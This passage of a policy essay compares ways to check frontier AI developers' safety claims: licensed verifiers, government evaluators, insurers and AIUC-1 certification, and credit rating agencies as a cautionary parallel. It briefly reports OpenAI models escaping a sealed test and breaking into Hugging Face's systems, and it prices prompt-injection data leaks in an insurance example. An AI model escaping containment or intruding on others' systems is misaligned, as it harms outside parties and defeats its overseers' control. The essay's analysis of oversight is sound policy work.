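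The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as targets of a clause that bars states from placing new obligations of this kind on developers. Voluntary certification of the sort Fathom proposes might survive because it imposes no obligations. Developers could then have to undergo a federal review that brings no legal reward, while a voluntary state review offers a large one.

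### Whether the threat of losing a licence is enough

Verifiers may be too lenient with the companies that pay them, as many people think credit rating agencies were before 2008. Supporters answer that accreditors oversee the verifiers. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN told Fathom that people will always suspect partiality in a "pay-for-play business", and that accreditors exist to make sure everyone follows the rules.

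The FRONTIER Act has several checks of this kind. The Under Secretary can order a fresh assessment to test a verifier's findings. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether verifiers were independent of the industry. The Under Secretary must also revoke a verifier's licence on certain findings, for example that the verifier has lost its independence or that a model it approved fell short of the standard. If a model fell short, the verifier can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer didn't carry it out. This gives verifiers a reason to report problems, but perhaps also to list many minor warnings to protect themselves.

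A simple calculation shows how strong the threat of losing a licence would have to be. Suppose eight developers have to hire a verifier, and each of four verifiers has two clients who pay the same fee. One verifier finds a serious problem. If it reports the problem in full, there is a 20% chance that the client will leave and the verifier will lose half its income, an expected loss of 10%. If it softens the report, it risks losing its licence and therefore all its income. Reporting in full is the better financial choice only if the chance of being caught and losing the licence is above 10%.

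With two verifiers instead of four, each client would provide a quarter of a verifier's income, and a 5% chance of losing the licence would be enough. But a regulator would find it hard to close one of only two verifiers, because half the industry would have to move to the other. The duty to hire a verifier begins within a year or so of the first licence, so at the start there might be only one verifier. The calculation leaves out professional pride and the value of a reputation for strictness, both of which favour honesty. It also assumes that clients can leave easily. The bill doesn't set a minimum term for a verifier's contract or make a developer explain why it has switched, though the Under Secretary's rules could require both. Assigning verifiers at random would take the choice away from developers.

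A verifier's chance of being caught depends on whether the regulator can recognise a bad verdict. If the standard is a maximum accident rate, the regulator can count accidents. But catastrophes are rare, and a model can go for years without causing one even if its developer's precautions are poor. The bill's standard also requires verifiers to weigh a model's expected benefits against a risk that nobody knows how to measure well. Two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions, and a lenient one could defend almost any answer as a matter of judgement. If Cotra is right that nobody knows enough to write a standard yet, the regulator won't know enough to revoke a licence for misapplying one, except in flagrant cases.

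The regulator would therefore need evidence that doesn't come through the verifier. Germer (2026) objects in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time. The bill makes developers and verifiers keep reports and supporting material for five years, which helps only if someone recorded the important decisions. Employees could fill some gaps, and the bill lets them report incidents confidentially. But *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the sponsors dropped the whistleblower protections that were in their earlier draft, so an employee who contradicted a verifier's report would be taking a risk.

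Lawsuits would add little pressure on verifiers. The FRONTIER Act makes licensed verifiers immune from claims over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that leads to death or serious injury. It forbids them to mislead knowingly but sets no fine. Some protection may be justified, because Fathom reports that open-ended liability keeps evaluators out of the field, and a small firm could not survive a billion-dollar judgment. But the bill's immunity goes much further, and leaves loss of the licence as almost the only penalty. Under the rival design of compulsory insurance, an insurer that judged the risk too leniently would have to pay for the damage.

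The scheme then depends on the office that grants and withdraws licences. It would need people able to repeat a verifier's work and willing to close a firm that the industry depends on. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that the earlier draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above the normal federal scale, and that the bill has neither provision. The bill lets the office charge developers fees only to cover the cost of registering them, so the money for checking the verifiers would have to come from the federal budget.

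## The case for government evaluators and supervisors

A government office needs much of the same expertise to recognize when a licensed verifier has misjudged a model as it would need to assess the model itself. Some researchers conclude that public bodies should do the most sensitive assessments directly.

Supporters of government evaluation point to powers that private evaluators lack. A government can compel a developer to hand over records, whereas any company could have left METR's pilot without telling the public. Officials with security clearances can test a model against classified knowledge about weapons. An inspector with legal authority can continue an inspection after the company wants it to end. Governments can also order changes, although Casper and colleagues found that they have rarely done so for AI.

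A public body could use these powers, for example, to test models directly. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) compares this with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards.

A government can also supervise a company continuously, as bank examiners do. The Federal Reserve assigns teams of examiners to the largest American banks all year. They read internal records, question managers and tell the banks what to fix. Similar supervisors could follow an AI developer's internal models and security between releases, which a test before release can't do.

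A government can also leave the examining to private firms and inspect those firms' work, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) does in accounting. This kind of overseer needs far less access to the companies being examined.

### What exists in late 2026

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission, acting through the office, demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself or through experts it appoints. The Commission can require access to a model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the EU market, and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission put the office's staff at more than 125 in 2025, but their work also includes research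 programmes and promoting the use of AI. The public sees little of how the office assesses a particular model.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a directorate of the government's science and technology department, has no such powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. But the paper also points out that the institute depends on developers' goodwill for access, and that only legislation could change this. The institute's budget is about $80 million a year.

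In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. According to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), officials wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the developers shared the models with partners. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, noted that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model. The administration then dropped its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Access resumed after 17 days, which can be long enough to cover a model's whole testing period before release.

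The institute does publish research. One study found that two leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well at cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. This helps a minister who wants to know how fast dangerous skills are spreading, but it's less useful to a company choosing between two closed models.

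The American body, part of the Commerce Department, was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Developers share their models with it voluntarily. One director lasted only days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. In June a House committee voted to advance a bill by Jay Obernolte, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). In August members of Congress began asking why CAISSI had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed.

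A June 2026 executive order also set up a classified assessment of models' hacking abilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that developers who take part give the government access to the most capable models for up to 30 days before "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, receive them. The director of the National Security Agency sets the standard for choosing these models and decides which ones meet it.

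### Which work the government should do itself

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) offer a way to divide the work. They studied nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European, in fields including aviation, medical software, accounting and nuclear plant cybersecurity. They split each audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it, and recorded who did each part.

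They also estimated how "critical" the audits in each industry were. An audit is more critical if an accident could badly hurt outsiders, if experts are unsure about the risk, if checking the company's claims is expensive, or if the information is sensitive. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where audits were critical and a few companies dominated the industry. In aviation, officials are heavily involved in all three parts of the audit. For devices that emit radio signals, private auditors collect and judge the evidence on security, and officials judge only the auditors.

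Stein and colleagues propose a procedure based on this pattern. A government should first ask how critical an audit is. If it is highly critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do it, because an auditor the company selects has a reason to be lenient. For less critical audits, the government should ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Private firms have an advantage when there are many audits to do and the information isn't sensitive.

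For AI, this means officials should take a direct part in tests that bear on national security and require deep access to a model, such as attempts to draw out dangerous abilities by examining its internal workings. Private auditors under public oversight could check a developer's governance, most of its security, and its scores on standard benchmarks that need only an ordinary user's access. This division of work could change over time. In several of the industries, including aviation and healthcare, officials learned from continued access to companies, wrote more standard guidelines, and gradually left more auditing to private firms.

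Stein and colleagues also suggest that a slow-moving public body might cope because so few companies build the most advanced models. But Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can go out of date within days. If so, even a few companies could create a lot of work.

More basically, the study describes how industries divide audits but does not measure whether the division works, as Stein and colleagues acknowledge. It ranks the monitoring of financial securities among the less critical kinds of audit, with about 30 public staff, yet securities that almost everyone had judged too favourably helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. An industry may have few public inspectors because officials underestimated the danger. The study is therefore weak evidence that governments assign audits well, though it gives a good account of what they consider when assigning them.

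*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues) applies similar reasoning to the narrower question of who should write the tests. A public body can write them itself, write them jointly with contractors, pay outside groups to write them independently, or leave the job to AI companies. The memo recommends first working out who is capable of developing a given test, then choosing among them by speed and independence.

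In the memo's examples, who should develop a test depends on the information and access it requires. A thorough test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon may require classified information and extensive access to the model, so a public body should develop it in-house. A study of whether a model helps people use unclassified biological knowledge requires neither, so the memo favours paying several outside groups, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to develop tests of their own. It makes the same recommendation for tests of hacking ability that need only ordinary access.

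A company's conflict of interest matters less if officials can tell when its test doesn't work. This is why the memo includes questions about how easily a public body could verify a test and how long it would take to discover a bad one. Companies and government already share some of this work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a Scale AI benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry.

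Thurnherr and colleagues also want public bodies to consider negotiating access on behalf of outside evaluators, which would make those evaluators less dependent on contracts with the companies they test. They warn against relying on one institute for everything, because a budget cut could then disable the whole system.

### Political direction

Critics of public evaluators worry that elected leaders will interfere with the findings. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (October 2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Two former officials then told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could alter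 or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

Nobody has produced evidence that the White House changed a finding. But CAISSI has stopped publishing its reports, so outsiders would be unlikely to notice such a change. If it still published them, outsiders could see whether its verdicts became milder after its staff began answering to different people.

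Supporters of public testing can reply that several governments now do it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries with bodies like Britain's, so a finding that one government suppresses might come out through another. This works only if developers give more than one country access, and the White House's September request showed how easily that access can end. A legal right of access, such as the EU AI Office has, would be harder for a foreign government to end with a request to a company.

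### Pay and numbers

AI companies can pay far more than governments, so public bodies may struggle to hire people who understand the models. Britain's experience is encouraging, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its institute has brought leading technical experts into government despite paying less than the private sector. But the institute had a fairly generous budget and a prominent role, and CAISSI has neither a comparable budget nor stable leadership.

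The number of staff matters as much as their quality. Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body auditing AI in a jurisdiction as large as the United States might need hundreds of people. They scaled the staff of other regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry in 2024, which they put at $25 billion. The staffing ratio for aviation implied 600 to 900 people, and the ratio for medical devices implied 100 to 200. They call these estimates rough. If each employee costs $200,000 a year, CAISSI's entire budget would pay for 50, with nothing left for computing.

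Stein and colleagues suggest funding public evaluation partly through industry fees and keeping a pool of accredited outside experts for officials to call on at busy times. Compulsory fees don't give a company the leverage it has over an auditor it can replace. But a regulator whose budget grows with the industry has some reason to want the industry to grow.

### Dependence on the company, and the Beim report

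Public evaluators also need a developer's cooperation to understand the material they review. Even an evaluator who can demand any document has to know which ones to ask for, and often learns this from the developer's employees. Years of such contact can lead the evaluator to see things as the developer does.

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises some of the largest American banks, had this problem before the 2008 crisis. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to lead a review of its supervision. Beim's report found that supervisors had been too deferential to the banks and that employees were afraid to speak up. CU Times (2014) quotes a supervisor from a footnote in the report: "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the [regulatory] capture set in."

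These supervisors had legal authority and access to confidential records, and their pay didn't depend on winning the banks as customers. The case is strong evidence that public powers alone don't prevent capture. It is less clear how far it applies to an ordinary government department, because banks elect six of the New York Fed's nine directors.

Knowing about the problem may not have solved it. Carmen Segarra, a former examiner at the New York Fed, claimed that it fired her for following the report's recommendations. She had secretly recorded meetings while working there, when the Fed had offices inside Goldman Sachs. ProPublica and NPR argued that the recordings showed the culture had not changed, which the New York Fed strongly denied. The opening statement in the U.S. *Senate Hearing 113-570* expressed fear that the New York Fed had gone back to "business as usual". It also quoted a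 Fed official's 2011 warning that a better framework would help "only if day-to-day supervision is well executed".

A resident AI supervisor would face similar pressures, and the gap in knowledge would probably be larger, since the developer's staff would understand a new model much better than any outsider could. Defenders of public supervision can answer that private evaluators who work inside companies face the same pressures, and that a legislature can at least call a public supervisor to account. In the New York case, senators were still asking about the supervisors' culture five years after Beim's review.

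### Secrecy

Governments can protect sensitive information, but they often keep their conclusions secret too. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. Outside experts can't criticise a standard they haven't read, and an insurer or a hospital learns nothing from a classified result, however good the test was.

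Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model helped to design a weapon could help someone else design one. But Thurnherr and colleagues note that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, and the British institute publishes comparisons of models' hacking abilities. A government could keep the dangerous details secret and still say which models it tested, how long it had to test them and what it concluded.

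For the parts that must stay classified, the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, give a second opinion as assessors between the developers and the agencies that make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and they don't rely on developers for money because their government contracts restrict outside work. However, they depend on the Defense Department, which would choose them for the job and also oversees the National Security Agency.

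## The case for insurers, buyers and investors with money at stake

A nonprofit, a licensed verifier or a government office that misjudges a model doesn't have to pay for the damage. Some legal scholars and insurance specialists think people who lose money when they get it wrong should judge models instead. They mostly mean insurers, though corporate customers, lenders and shareholders also have money at risk.

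*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) applies this argument to commercial testing. By some estimates more than 500 British firms sell assurance about AI, but few if any hold a certificate from the national accreditation service. A firm that gets an assessment wrong mainly risks its reputation, but an insurer that relies on that assessment has to pay claims, so it has a reason to learn which testers are good. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for an AI insurance startup that would gain if this view prevailed.

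### Compulsory insurance instead of chosen verifiers

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to make liability insurance compulsory for AI developers. In *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, Weil (2026) shares the common worry that verifiers will go easy on the developers that choose and pay them. He doubts that the threat of losing a licence would prevent this, because a government able to second-guess verifiers' technical judgements would have little reason to outsource the work.

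Supporters of verifiers often cite Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products and charges their manufacturers. Weil replies that fire insurers backed the laboratory when it began in 1894, because they paid when buildings burned. Charging manufacturers works now because the people who buy an appliance are usually the ones it could hurt, and they want it to be safe. AI can hurt people who never bought it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a sealed test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the think tank CSIS, Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI and so had little leverage over it.

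Weil's proposal would legally require each developer to carry a minimum level of liability insurance. The insurer would do the verifier's job, either with its own specialists or by hiring an independent evaluator. It would lose money on claims if it charged too little, and lose the client if it charged too much. Developers would get no legal immunity in return for buying a policy.

The insurer would express its judgement partly through the premium. It could look at a model's training compute, its safety tests and how widely the developer deploys it, and charge extra where the evidence was unclear. Developers could then save money by making their models easier to evaluate. The insurer could also require the developer to fix a particular fault as a condition of cover, and reassess the risk when the developer began a major training run or released a model's weights for anyone to download.

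Premiums for the same amount of cover would also make it possible to compare developers on a single scale, which METR's reviews don't do. Other readers would benefit only if they could see the premiums and the reasoning behind them, so Weil would require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for any that are false.

Weil thinks the government could run this scheme without technical expertise, since it would only set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent. This seems too optimistic, because officials can't choose a sensible minimum, or tell whether an insurer has enough capital, without some idea of how much damage a model could do.

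Insurance also depends on laws that make developers pay for the harm they cause. Weil and Arnold (2025) told California's AI policy group that insurance probably wouldn't work without liability. If victims can't prove that a developer was at fault, its insurer can safely ignore the harm.

### From a system card to a premium

An insurer prices a policy by estimating how often it will have to pay and how much. Trout and colleagues would start with test results and records of how customers use an AI system. They would then adjust the estimate for the system's safeguards and the industry using the system, and add a charge for the chance that many customers suffer losses at once.

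Suppose a system card reports that hidden instructions in a web page cause a model to leak data in one of every 1,000 attempts. An insurer expects 5,000 such attempts a year against one customer, with each leak costing $40,000. The expected loss is five leaks, or $200,000, a year. If an outside tester then finds that the card's attacks were too easy to resist and the true rate is one in 200, the expected loss rises to $1 million. The insurer would gladly pay for that correction, but it would still have to get the number of attempts and the cost of a leak from other sources.

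Rare disasters are harder to price, and a policy limit changes what the insurer cares about. Suppose a developer buys a policy that pays up to $500 million per accident. All the figures in this example are assumptions.

| | Moderate accident | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 2% | 0.1% |
| Damage | $200 million | $50 billion |
| Expected damage per year | $4 million | $50 million |
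| Most the insurer would pay | $200 million | $500 million |
| Insurer's expected payout per year | $4 million | $0.5 million |

The expected damage is $54 million a year, but the insurer expects to pay only $4.5 million, a twelfth of it. If the insurer adds a third to that for costs, uncertainty and profit, the premium is $6 million.

Suppose a new safeguard would halve the chance of the catastrophe. It would reduce expected damage by $25 million a year but save the insurer only $250,000, so the insurer wouldn't offer a large discount for the safeguard or spend much to find out whether it worked. And because the insurer would pay $500 million whether the catastrophe did $50 billion of damage or $500 billion, it would have no financial reason to find out which is more likely.

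The developer would owe the rest but could pay only until its money ran out. As an essay in Noema points out, a company already facing bankruptcy has no further financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

Raising the policy limit would give the insurer more reason to study catastrophes but leave the developer with less to lose. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) identifies the limit as the main influence on moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when insured. Insurers can counter this by making the developer pay part of each claim and by monitoring its conduct.

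### The market in 2026

Most insurers haven't yet tried to price AI separately. Trout and colleagues estimate that in March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in older policies that don't mention AI. Insurers are now trying to remove that exposure. CSIS counts more than 60 that filed for permission to exclude AI from standard business policies, and state regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. One insurer's wording excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a customer could lose cover merely because someone suing it mentioned AI. Another insurer, AIG, has said it has no current plans to use its exclusion.

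An exclusion applies equally to careful and careless companies, so it doesn't show which model is safer. CSIS also cites a June analysis in which the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re found that insurers couldn't evaluate the most advanced models because developers restricted access and public tests had become too easy. Insurers were left to "price uncertainty rather than risk".

Specialists are beginning to fill the gap. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. It agrees a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system does worse. Armilla AI covers losses of up to $25 million. Harbor, a startup described in Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026), plans to monitor a company's AI agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. These policies are small compared with the claims leading developers face. OpenAI reportedly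 had cover of up to $300 million, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in a single copyright settlement.

### AIUC-1 and who pays for it

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, links insurance to a published standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reported that one founder had been an early Anthropic employee and another METR's chief operating officer. To get a certificate, an agent's maker must pass an audit of its safeguards and a set of simulated attacks, which AIUC repeats every quarter. AIUC insures losses of up to $50 million.

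The company that builds the agent pays for certification. In *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AIUC's founders put the price at five to six figures a year. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC. According to the auditing firm Schellman, AIUC first helps the customer fix its weaknesses and then runs the technical tests, and the auditor then assesses the evidence. BSI now competes with Schellman for this work, as BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* shows.

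In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that the customer chooses its auditor and decides which agent the audit covers. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares the arrangement with issuer-pays credit ratings.

AIUC's founders answer that a rating agency doesn't pay when it is wrong, whereas they earn less if the agents they approve cause large losses. Other insurers supply the capital, and AIUC's pay depends on how profitable the policies are. This difference is real, but it applies only to customers who buy the insurance. The founders expect some companies to want testing without a policy, and AIUC would earn a fee on those certificates without losing money from claims.

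AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that develop models and write system cards. It covers agents that businesses build on top of models such as Claude or GPT. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by faults in the underlying model for now, because one fault could affect thousands of customers at once. An insurer that followed this advice would have little reason to study Anthropic's or OpenAI's disclosures unless it also insured the developers themselves.

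### Customers, lenders and shareholders

Corporate customers can require evidence in their contracts. Zeltser advises anyone buying a certified agent to ask exactly which version, tools and data the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. A bank choosing among a dozen startups can insist on this. According to the auditing firm Sensiba, more than 250 security chiefs at large companies support AIUC-1, so a startup that wants their business has a reason to get certified.

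Customers have much less power over the largest developers. Three companies supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use, and CSIS reports that even large customers accept terms from these companies that they would refuse from other suppliers. OpenAI's standard contract limits its liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that spends $2 million a year and loses $40 million could recover at most 5% of the loss. Developers do promise to cover customers against copyright claims, so they can offer better terms when they want to.

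Lenders can refuse to finance a company that has no insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recalls that insurers cut back terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Major construction projects then stopped, because bank loans often required that cover. Banks could make similar demands of AI companies. But a bank wants its loan repaid and may only check that the borrower has a policy, leaving the insurer to examine the technology.

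Shareholders have a reason to read disclosures closely and have stock analysts to help them, but their interests may differ from the public's. A shareholder can lose no more than the investment, and may gain many times that if the company comes to dominate the market. Trout describes a race in which startups promise investors very fast growth. An investor could fully understand a risk report, conclude that the danger falls mostly on other people, and still want the model released early.

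### Missing data and competition on price

The strongest evidence against relying on insurers comes from cybersecurity. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, argue that more than two decades of cyber insurance did little to make customers safer. Companies hid most incidents, so insurers didn't know how common attacks were. Insurers assessed customers with questionnaires that missed important technical details, and many kept using them because more intrusive checks might have driven customers to a competitor. Most set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often brought no discount. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many premiums.

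Insurers also sometimes made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied could discourage investigators from recording what had gone wrong, in case the findings helped someone sue. An AI insurer could likewise find it cheaper to protect a developer from lawsuits than to make the developer's models safer.

Trout accepts much of this history but thinks AI insurers can do better, because they can cheaply attack a live AI system to see how it fails. Nobody could do that with a nuclear reactor. Even so, nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which proved roughly right, while a government report had estimated one per 20,000 years. Cyber insurers have also begun scanning customers' systems continuously instead of relying on annual forms.

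Trout adds that even crude premiums based on a company's size would discourage reckless growth. That may be true, but an insurer could set such premiums without interpreting any safety disclosures, so two developers with equal sales would pay the same however different their risk reports were.

Weil expects competition to make prices accurate, because an insurer that charges too little loses money. This works for frequent losses, but less well for rare ones. In the example above, an insurer that ignored the catastrophe could charge a ninth less than its rivals and would have a 99% chance of getting through ten years without one. Trout would prefer a single specialist insurer for catastrophic risks, ideally a mutual owned jointly by the developers. Such an insurer couldn't lose clients to a cheaper rival. Its owners would all profit from rapid progress, though each would also pay for the others'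 accidents.

Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a captive, an insurer owned by the company it insures. A developer insured this way would be back to assessing itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly both considered captives.

### Losses no insurer can cover

Weil concedes that no private insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. The COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost more. Weil writes that an insurer has no more at stake in such risks than a paid auditor does. Weil would therefore keep public oversight for these risks, and would also let courts award punitive damages after near misses.

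Weil also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary claims, such as better containment and protection against theft, reduce catastrophic risk too. That is plausible for a breakout like the one at Hugging Face, but less convincing for biological weapons. Filters against dangerous biology requests do little to prevent ordinary claims over bad advice or leaked data, so an insurer concerned with those claims could easily have overlooked the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's filters.

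Another remedy is to share the largest losses among developers. American nuclear operators already do this under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which makes all of them contribute after a serious accident at any one plant. CSIS describes a version for AI, drawn from Trout and colleagues' paper, in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million, an industry fund the next tens of billions, and the government only the losses beyond that. If the fund held $20 billion, halving the chance of the catastrophe in the example would save the developers as a group $10 million a year in expected payments, compared with the $250,000 it saved the insurer. Developers would therefore have much more reason to check each other's safety claims.

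A public backstop would help victims and might persuade insurers to offer cover they would otherwise refuse, but it would also move the largest losses to taxpayers. CSIS reports a warning from Trout and colleagues that the American backstop for terrorism insurance has worked as a subsidy and encouraged moral hazard. The government would be insuring the losses that private insurers had least reason to study, and would need its own evaluators to judge how likely those losses were.

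## Does the payer shape the verdict? Credit ratings before 2008

Weil's main example in objecting to AI developers choosing and paying their own verifiers is the credit rating agencies. Before 2008, Moody's, S&P and Fitch gave their top grade to thousands of mortgage securities whose sellers paid for the grades, and within a few years the agencies had withdrawn most of those grades. If the payment caused the mistake, developer-paid verification of AI looks like a bad idea. But borrowers also paid for the ratings of ordinary company bonds, and those ratings held up much better through the same crisis, so payment can't fully explain the mistake.

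### How borrowers came to pay and rules came to depend on ratings

In 1909 John Moody published a book that gave letter grades to most listed American railroad bonds. The grades were based largely on public information, and no regulation referred to them. Investors evidently found them useful anyway. *The Value of Ratings* (Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt, 2023) found that when Moody graded a bond lower than its price implied, investors began to demand a higher return on it.

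Investors used to pay for ratings through subscriptions. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds, and S&P did the same for corporate bonds in 1974. The economist Lawrence White has suggested several possible reasons for the change, including that photocopiers had made it easy to share a subscriber's manual and that the bankruptcy of the Penn Central railroad in 1970 had made issuers keener to prove that they were sound.

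Official reliance on ratings grew over the same period. American bank regulators had used ratings since the 1930s to limit which bonds a bank could hold. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of nationally recognised rating agencies, which other regulators and Congress adopted. Seven firms had the status at first, but mergers reduced them to three, and the SEC admitted no new firms until 2003. By then a bank's required capital depended partly on the ratings of its investments, and some pension funds could not buy anything below "investment grade", the upper part of the scale.

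These rules made a high grade valuable to a seller even if no buyer believed it. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, published in 2011 after a two-year inquiry, found that the rules increased demand for top ratings and pressured the agencies to supply them. The agencies also faced little legal risk, because judges accepted that ratings were opinions protected by the First Amendment. S&P used a standard disclaimer telling readers not to rely on its ratings when making investment decisions, although the law required many of them to use the ratings.

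No one in government checked the agencies' methods either. Congress did not give the SEC clear authority over the agencies until 2006, and the same law barred it from regulating the substance of their models. In *Written Statement of Frank L. Raiter* (2010), Raiter, who had run S&P's mortgage ratings until 2005, listed the lack of SEC oversight first among the causes of the failure.

Official reliance on ratings is also hard to undo. *Asymmetry in Empowering and Disempowering Private Intermediaries* (Kruck, 2017) argues that regulators who tried to stop using ratings after the crisis found few substitutes, because decades of dependence had left them without the skills to assess credit themselves. Where they removed ratings from the rules, investors kept using them out of habit. Kruck expects the same difficulty whenever an intermediary starts out strong and holds a lot of authority for a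 long time. A legislature that may want to drop AI verifiers later should therefore be careful about what legal consequences it attaches to their verdicts now.

### How a risky mortgage became a AAA security

A bank makes a residential mortgage-backed security by pooling thousands of home loans and selling claims on the borrowers' payments. It divides the claims into layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs losses first, and the top one loses money only after all the tranches below it are wiped out.

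Suppose a pool contains $1 billion of loans, and a rating agency uses a model to calculate that the top tranche needs a 30% cushion to be rated AAA. The bank can then sell $700 million of AAA securities. If losses on the loans reach 20%, holders of the AAA securities get all their money back. If losses reach 40%, they lose $100 million, or a seventh of their investment. The rating therefore depends on the agency's estimate of how bad losses could get.

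Banks then repeated the process with the lower-rated tranches. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) could pool the BBB tranches of a hundred mortgage deals and divide them into new tranches, some of which also got AAA ratings. The agencies' CDO models combined the existing ratings with assumptions about how likely the tranches were to fail together. They included no new analysis of the mortgages, so any mistake in the first round of ratings carried over into the second.

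The bank arranging a deal sent the agency a proposed structure and a spreadsheet of the loans. An analyst ran the figures through the agency's model and often negotiated with the bank about how particular features would affect the ratings. A committee then voted on the ratings. The agency published them if the bank accepted them, and normally got paid only if it published. A bank that disliked the result could appeal or go to another agency.

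The three agencies' combined annual revenue doubled between 2002 and 2007, to more than $6 billion. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's staff report *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, Moody's rated $4.7 trillion of mortgage-backed securities and $736 billion of CDOs between 2000 and 2007. The commission found in its final report that Moody's gave nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities a triple-A rating in those years, while only six private-sector companies in the United States held that rating in early 2010. In 2006, Moody's gave about 30 of these triple-A ratings every working day.

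House prices then stopped rising, and borrowers who had counted on refinancing began to default. In July 2007 Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of mortgage securities within days of each other, and on 30 January 2008 S&P downgraded or put on watch more than 8,000 in one day. The commission found that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated triple-A in 2006. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, said that among subprime securities, which were backed by loans to people with weak credit, 93% of those issued in 2006 with AAA ratings had fallen to junk status, or below investment grade.

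Many of the cuts were also deep. Benmelech reports in *The Credit Rating Crisis* that the agencies lowered 500 tranches by more than ten notches (steps on the rating scale) in November 2007 alone.

A downgrade doesn't necessarily mean a loss. In *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, Ospina and Uhlig (2018) found that AAA mortgage-backed securities had lost only about 2.3% of their value to defaults by 2013. The AAA tranches of CDOs lost far more. Levin put the historical expected loss on AAA investments at under 0.05%, so even the mortgage-backed securities lost more than 40 times what the grade implied. The agencies were badly wrong by their own standard, but many holders of AAA mortgage securities who didn't have to sell in the panic got most of their money back.

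### When it pays to inflate a rating

Rating agencies have always said they wouldn't risk their reputation for a fee. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a mathematical model to find out when that is true.

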